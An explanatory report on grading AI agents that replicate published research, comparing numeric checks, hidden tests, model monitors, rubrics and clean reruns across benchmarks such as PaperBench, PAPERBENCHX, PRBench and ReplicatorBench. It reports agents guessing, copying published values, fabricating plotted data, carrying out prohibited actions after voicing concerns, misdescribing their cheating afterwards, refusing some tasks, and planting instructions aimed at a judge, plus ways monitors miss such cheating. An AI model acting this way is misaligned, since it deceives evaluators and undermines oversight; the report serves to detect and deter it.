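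The evidence from scientific work is more encouraging but much scarcer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a review of the model calls and all the submitted code from two AI research projects, which found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This surprised the reviewers, and seven of 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics. However, these agents were writing research papers, so they had no published value to copy and no unit tests to pass.

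### Hidden tests and fresh inputs

Keeping the tests hidden stops an agent from fitting its code to them. This works best if the grader runs the submission in a separate environment, where the agent can't read or change the test files. A benchmark can still show the agent a few tests and hide the rest. Code that passes all the visible tests but fails most of the hidden ones may have been written just to fit the visible ones, although an honest mistake can produce the same pattern. Hidden tests don't help if the model has memorized the original code or the agent can find it online.

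Changing the input data more directly prevents an agent from passing by recalling the published answer. For the star count, the benchmark team could delete a random 10% of the stars before giving the agent the data. The right answer would fall from 864,268 to about 778,000, and would typically vary by a few hundred depending on which stars were deleted. An agent that submitted the published figure would fail. The team would get each new answer by rerunning the reference code.

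Testing the code on altered data only works if the change moves the answer by more than the tolerance. Deleting 10% of the galaxies from a large sample barely changes their median mass. Errors that cancel by coincidence on the original data will usually stop cancelling on new data, but some errors always cancel. For example, code that doubles both speed and distance still gives the right outflow rate for any galaxy. The altered result also has no published value to compare against, so the grader depends entirely on the reference code being correct.

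*ReplicatorBench* requires agents to find new data, so the number in the original paper is no longer the answer. It covers 39 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The overall outcome is binary and therefore easy to guess, but the benchmark also divides the work into three stages with 3,128 gradable checkpoints.

### Instructions not to guess

ReplicationBench instructs agents to return "None" instead of guessing, which gives an honest agent a clear way to report failure. The prompt also bans phrases like "Let's provide reasonable values". The unmasked runs show that these instructions weren't enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models break rules too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

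A scoring rule could support the instruction. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. An agent with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of a quarter of a point, that threshold is 20%. But an agent that did a careful analysis and made one mistake would lose the same quarter point as one that guessed wrong. A penalty also would not discourage copying, because a copied answer is almost certain to pass.

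### Automated monitors

A monitor is a language model that reads the agent's log and looks for cheating. Ye and colleagues found that monitors could easily catch most cases, especially guesses, but did not report a detection rate or the number of false alarms. Guesses are easier to catch when the agent says it is guessing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, so more than a quarter did not.

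Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI improved its monitor several times and checked it against known examples of cheating, but still treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

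False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10% of runs involve cheating, about a third of the flagged runs are honest. That share rises to about 85% if only 1% of runs involve cheating. People therefore need to check what the monitor flags. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from past agent evaluations, though it warns that its tool may have missed others.

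Planted shortcuts avoid the need for a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to existing tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A replication benchmark could similarly replace a result in the paper with a false value. An agent that submitted the false value would almost certainly have copied it. This method detects only use of the planted shortcut, so it would miss an agent that remembered the true value.

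An agent's memory of the published result can also influence its analysis in a way that is very hard to detect. The agent can try different ways of cleaning the data until its output matches. Its code does produce the submitted number, and each choice may look reasonable by itself. A monitor might notice that the agent stopped trying alternatives as soon as it got the published value, but a careful researcher fixing a bug could leave much the same log.

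### A zero for detected cheating

In ResearchBench, a task scored zero if the team detected cheating. This removes unearned points but deters cheating only weakly, because an agent that honestly returns "None" also gets zero. An agent that can't do the task therefore loses nothing by cheating, and gains a point if nobody notices. Giving zero for the whole paper would be a stronger deterrent, but a false alarm would then remove the points the agent had earned on the paper's other tasks.

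Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. If several agents work on a replication and share their attempts, the benchmark team should also remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

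## What do rubrics and clean reruns add?

An agent can pass a numeric check with a calculation that a specialist would reject. Many simulations divide space into a grid, and the answer depends on how fine the grid is. Researchers check for convergence by refining the grid until the answer stops changing. An agent that skips this step and uses a coarse grid may still get a number within tolerance by luck. Neither that number nor a unit test of the agent's functions would reveal the omission.

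Numeric checks and unit tests can also miss that an agent replaced the paper's method with an easier one. They often don't show whether the agent's evidence supports the paper's claim. For example, if a paper claims that a new antenna outperforms an old one, an agent could match the new antenna's published value without simulating the old one.

Rubrics address these gaps by crediting the method, the run and the conclusion separately. Clean reruns show whether the submitted code can produce the submitted results.

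### PaperBench and its 8,316 criteria

OpenAI's *PaperBench* uses both a rubric and a clean rerun. Agents replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without using the original authors' code. Each agent submits its own code with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which should run all the experiments. The grader copies the submission to a fresh machine, runs the script for up to 12 hours, and keeps the log and any new files.

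Each paper's rubric is a tree that splits the replication into the paper's main contributions, then splits those further until each "leaf" is a single criterion that the submission either meets or doesn't. Every score above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a paper has two experiments with weights of 3 and 1, and the first splits into five equally weighted criteria, each of those five is worth 3/4 × 1/5, or 0.15, of the paper's score.

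The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria of three types:

- *Code Development* (3,674): the source code appears to implement a step correctly;
- *Execution* (4,076): the script actually carried out a step;
- *Result Match* (566): the output agrees with a result in the paper.

The total number of criteria makes the benchmark look bigger than it is. One paper on neural networks that solve physics equations accounts for 1,963 criteria, nearly a quarter of them, but only 5% of the score, because the benchmark averages scores across papers.

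A Result Match criterion can cover a pattern that is awkward to express as a number with a tolerance. For example, one such criterion requires that removing part of a forecasting method lowers its accuracy in every setup the original authors tested.

Only 7% of the criteria concern results, although their share of the score also depends on their weights. The 2025 scores show how much credit an agent could earn without reaching the results.

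| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

o1 matched none of the papers' results and still scored 24.4%. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although human experts need at least several days to replicate one of these papers, so most submissions probably never ran the full experiments. The human participants, who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, also earned most of their credit for code. OpenAI's team included the other two types of criteria so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. They do that well, but a reader who takes 24% to mean that o1 replicated a quarter of the research would be badly wrong.

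### How accurate is the model judge?

Grading one submission by hand took OpenAI's experts tens of hours, so the team built a judge from a language model, o3-mini. For each criterion, the judge receives the paper, the criterion and the relevant files, and decides whether the submission meets it. If the code is too long to read at once, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten, so it can fail correct code because it picked the wrong files.

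The team tested the judge on partial replications of five papers that people had already graded. Its F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed, and recall is the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed. The published figure averages over papers and over both pass and fail decisions. Random guessing scored 0.49.

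The judge did best on Result Match criteria (0.94) and worst on Code Development (0.72), probably because it can compare a result with the paper directly but has to work out whether unfamiliar code is correct just by reading it.

The judge was right about 83% of the time. Like any grader that errs in both directions, it tends to score weak submissions too high and strong ones too low, and averaging over hundreds of criteria doesn't remove this bias. If the judge were wrong equally often on criteria that a submission meets and on those it doesn't, a real gap of 60 points between two submissions would shrink to about 40.

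Newer models are probably much better judges. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find errors in policy-evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in test cases that each contained a single error. These figures don't count false alarms, and judging a replication is a different task, so a benchmark still has to compare its own judge with human graders.

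### Code-Dev and PaperBench's current standing

In 2025, a 12-hour o1 run on PaperBench cost about $400 per paper and grading cost another $66, for a total of more than $9,000 for all 20 papers. OpenAI therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which drops the clean rerun and all the Execution and Result Match criteria. The judge only reads the code. Agents don't need a graphics processor, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

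Code-Dev thus keeps the type of criterion that the judge grades least accurately and drops the type it grades most accurately. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. OpenAI's team found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full benchmark, so Code-Dev scores explain about a quarter of the variation in full scores. The team recommends Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

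It is hard to tell how well current models do on PaperBench. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed only one model, Kimi K2.5, with a score of 63.5% reported by its developer. The site doesn't specify which variant the score is for. The 2025 scores are out of date either way, since 63.5% would be about three times the best score in OpenAI's main 2025 experiment on the full benchmark, or a more modest gain over o1 on Code-Dev.

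Researchers still use the full version. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that evaluating all 20 papers with GPT-5.4 as the judge costs about $832, or $42 per paper, and that this limits repeat runs. Repeat runs matter because the 2025 scores for a single paper often varied widely from run to run.

### How PAPERBENCHX reruns a submission

*PAPERBENCHX*, released in October 2026 by the company UniPat AI, applies a similar approach outside machine learning. It has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, each based on a claim from a different paper. The agents use specialist software, such as simulators for antennas, light and molecules. The rubrics, which the agents don't see, contain 3,168 criteria, with a median of 38 per task.

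Grading has five steps:

1. The grader deletes all the output files, resets the environment and restores only the agent's submitted package.
2. It runs the package's `reproduce.sh` script with no internet access and within a time limit.
3. It freezes the files from this run so that nothing can change them. Only these files count as evidence.
4. A program checks whatever has a definite answer, such as file formats, units, consistency between numbers, and tolerances.
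5. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the criteria that require scientific interpretation, using the hidden rubric and an expert's reference results.

The agent can also submit a report, which may help the judge find evidence but cannot replace that evidence. If the agent reports that a simulation converged, the rerun must produce a record of the convergence.

In one public task, for example, the agent has to simulate how a layered grating reflects light at several slot widths. Some criteria check that the simulated grating has the right six layers and that its slots are deep enough. Others require raw output from real simulator runs, including runs at finer resolution. A third group covers the physics of the result, such as whether energy is conserved. If the simulation doesn't show a clear resonance, the agent must report it as unresolved rather than fill in the paper's value.

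The task score is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the score on criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. A submission counts as a full reproduction only if *R* is greater than 0.9, so a score of exactly 0.9 isn't enough. A missing file costs only the criteria that depend on it.

### A submission that scores 0.85

The example below applies an invented rubric to the galaxy outflow from the earlier sections. Suppose an agent separates the gas into its two components correctly and uses the right density, but enters a distance in the wrong unit in its last formula. Its outflow rate is then a thousand times too low.

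| Criterion | Stage | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the narrow and broad components separately | Modeling | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Uses the broad component's density for the outflow | Modeling | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Clean rerun produces fits for every group of pixels | Execution | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Logs show that the fits converged | Execution | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gas densities are within tolerance | Validation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
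| Every reported value comes from a file in the rerun | Validation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Outflow rate is within tolerance | Validation | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.85 |

The submission is not a full reproduction, because 0.85 is below the threshold. It would also score zero on a numeric task that required the outflow rate. The rubric shows that the agent lost points only in the last stage, where it earned 0.20 of the 0.35 available, or 57%.

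The submission's score depends on the weights. If the outflow rate had a weight of 0.08 and the other criteria shared the other 0.92, the same submission would score 0.92 and count as a full reproduction without the study's main result. A threshold of 0.9 allows a submission to miss any single criterion with a weight below 0.1, or any three of 38 equally weighted criteria. PAPERBENCHX's experts can prevent a submission from passing without the main result by giving that result enough weight, or the benchmark could require certain criteria regardless of the total.

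### Results on PAPERBENCHX

UniPat AI tested ten models, six of which appear below.

| Model | Mean score | Full reproductions (of 93) | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
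| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks. Opus 5 did those instead, so part of Fable's score belongs to another model.

The best model earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, and for 71 of the 93 tasks, no model produced a full reproduction. The scores by stage suggest why. The agent scored at least 80% on both Modeling and Execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of these were full reproductions. In most of the others, the agent built and ran something close to the right experiment but didn't get the evidence the claim needed.

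In one task, agents had to simulate a device that couples light into a chip. GPT-6 Astra got full credit for Execution but only 41.9% for Validation, because one kind of light barely entered the chip in its simulation. In another task, Opus 5 simulated a smartphone antenna and supplied detailed convergence records, but didn't reproduce the antenna's main property. The submission would also have failed a numeric check on that property, but the rubric also records that the simulation ran and converged, so the agent probably modelled the antenna incorrectly.

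The choice of judge is a weakness because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own submissions as well as its competitors'. UniPat AI also doesn't report how often the judge's decisions matched those of human experts. The team tested the grading on good, partial and deliberately corrupted submissions, including some that contained instructions aimed at the judge. These tests can reveal serious faults, but they don't provide an error rate like the one for PaperBench.

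### Fabricated data and wrong methods in PRBench

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts much more weight on the final numbers. Its 30 tasks come from physics groups at Peking University, and the agent has to write all the code itself from the paper. A grading agent then compares the submission with an expert's code and results. Accuracy of the data counts for 60% of the score, correctness of the code for 30%, and completeness and understanding of the method for 5% each.

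The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 34% overall in March 2026. It got 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completeness, but only 43% for its code and 21% for its data. If the four parts had equal weights, its total would have been 58.5%. Qiu and colleagues also counted the runs that scored above 0.9 on all four parts, and found none. This rule is stricter than a threshold on the total, because high scores on some parts can't offset low scores on others.

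In one nuclear-physics task, an agent replaced the paper's equations with a much simpler model. Its results for the nuclei's sizes and total energies were reasonably good, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against a tolerance of 0.5 million. A numeric task that graded only sizes and total energies might have passed this agent. Qiu and colleagues also found calculations that converged to the wrong solution, so a criterion that checks only for convergence can pass a wrong result.

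Some agents made up data when their code didn't work. In a task to simulate interacting quantum particles, one agent wrote what looked like a complete program, but its plotting scripts drew curves from fixed formulas instead of using the simulation. The files had the right format, but the task's instructions had banned hard-coded output.

A clean rerun alone would not catch this, since the scripts would draw the same curves every time. A rerun shows that the package produces the file, but somebody still has to check that the file comes from the simulation. PAPERBENCHX makes this kind of fabrication harder by requiring raw output and simulator logs, which the agent would have to fake as well. A clean rerun is better at catching results left over from earlier runs, numbers typed in by hand, and code that works only on the agent's own machine.

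### Good steps and wrong conclusions in ReplicatorBench

*ReplicatorBench* grades a longer process, from finding new data to deciding whether a published claim holds up. Its 39 studies come from SCORE, a US government programme in which researchers tested social-science claims on new data. Twenty studies met the human teams' criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not, so an agent that always confirms the published claim gets about half of them right.

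For most of the 3,128 checkpoints, a model judge compares the agent's work with the human team's documents. The checkpoints cover what the agent takes from the paper, its analysis plan, whether its code ran, and how it interpreted the output. A separate test first checked whether agents could find the data online, and GPT-5 found all the required sources in only three of 19 cases. Agents then received the new data and existing analysis code for the main experiment.

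High scores for the steps didn't guarantee the right conclusion.

| Model | Code execution | Interpretation | Correct conclusions (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 30 |
| o3 | 95.2% | 94.5% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 82.3% | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1% | 87.0% | 19 |

GPT-5-mini scored 87% for interpretation but did no better than a coin toss on the conclusions. In another run, an agent translated a study's code into Python but loaded the wrong dataset, from a file with nearly the right name. The program ran without errors, and the replication failed. A checkpoint for successful execution cannot detect this mistake, but a comparison with the expected number probably would.

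Scores on the benchmark also depend on the judge. GPT-4o assigned the interpretation scores above. When GPT-5 judged instead, o3's score dropped from 94.5% to 72.1%, moving it from first place to third, and GPT-4o's own score dropped from 82.3% to 53.4%. GPT-4o agreed more closely with human graders on a sample of checkpoints, so the stricter judge wasn't necessarily better. The humans agreed only moderately with each other, so the criteria are part of the problem.

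### The cost of a good rubric

Writing a rubric takes a lot of expert time. For PaperBench, OpenAI's team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help, and each rubric took tens of hours over several weeks. PAPERBENCHX needed about ten hours of doctoral-level work per task. Its rubrics are shorter, with a median of 38 criteria against an average of 416 in PaperBench, but the ten hours also cover building and testing the task.

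Shorter rubrics are also cheaper to grade. OpenAI's team merged the lower levels of one PaperBench rubric so that the judge scored whole branches at once. This cut the grading cost to a tenth and barely changed the score of the submission being graded, but the team saw worse results in other cases.

The main drawback of clean reruns is the computing time they take. The time limits for PAPERBENCHX's public tasks allow 5 to 73 hours for rerunning and grading a submission, usually about as long as the agent had to create it. A benchmark that reruns everything could therefore nearly double its computing bill. Good work can also fail a rerun, for example if the package needs to download a file or the script runs slightly over the limit. In PaperBench, a submission without a `reproduce.sh` file gets zero on all Execution and Result Match criteria, even if the agent obtained every result while it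 was working.

The table compares these methods with numeric checks, unit tests and expert reading. Many benchmarks combine several of them.

| Method | What the grader observes | Typical false pass | Typical false fail | Cost to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric check | The submitted values | A copied or guessed value | A correct value with different rounding or units | Low: a reliable value and a tolerance for each result | Almost nothing |
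| Unit tests | A function's output on chosen inputs | A mistake that none of the inputs expose | A valid answer in a different form | Moderate: reference code and well-chosen inputs | Low, unless a test runs a whole experiment |
| Rubric with a model judge | Code, logs and results, one criterion at a time | Plausible code that never produced the result | Correct work in a file the judge didn't read | High: ten hours per task to several tens per paper | About $40 to $70 per paper in PaperBench |
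| Clean rerun | Whether the package produces its results from scratch | A script that writes fixed values | A package that needs the internet or more time | Moderate: a stable environment and a tested way to start the run | Up to as much computing time as the agent used |
| Expert reading | The agent's log and code | An error outside the reader's specialty | A defensible choice that the reader dislikes | Low | Hours per run, or tens of hours with a full PaperBench rubric |

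### Exact answers, expert reading and training

The ReplicationBench team decided against rubrics partly because they were costly and the team trusted exact answers. Ye adds that some procedures were so subtle that the most informative approach was to have experts read the agents' logs and comment on them. In Ye's view, rubrics cost more than exact matching and are less informative than expert comments.

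Expert reading is a sensible choice for a volunteer project whose main aim was to find out how useful agents are to astrophysicists. An expert can notice a mistake that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a fit over too narrow a range of wavelengths. But expert reading doesn't scale to large numbers of runs. A rubric applies the same criteria to every run, which makes it better for comparing how far different models got.

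Ye thinks rubrics would be more attractive for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the differences between their scores. Suppose an agent passes a hard replication task 2% of the time. Under all-or-nothing grading, eight attempts will all score zero about 85% of the time (0.98⁸), and the model will learn nothing from them. With a rubric, the same attempts could score from 0.1 to 0.6, and training could reward the better ones.

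Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, did this with model-generated rubrics. The trained agent, Faraday, is small by current standards at 27 billion parameters, but it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks held back from training. OpenAI's team had found in 2025 that models struggled to write reliable rubrics, so automatic generation seems to have improved a lot. Hughes reports that the judge's scores were consistent and agreed with human assessments.

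The judge's errors also matter more in training than in testing. If the judge tends to accept well-organized code that doesn't work, thousands of rewarded attempts can teach the agent to write such code. Higher rubric scores are therefore more convincing if the agent also does better on a separate check, such as a comparison with hidden numeric results.
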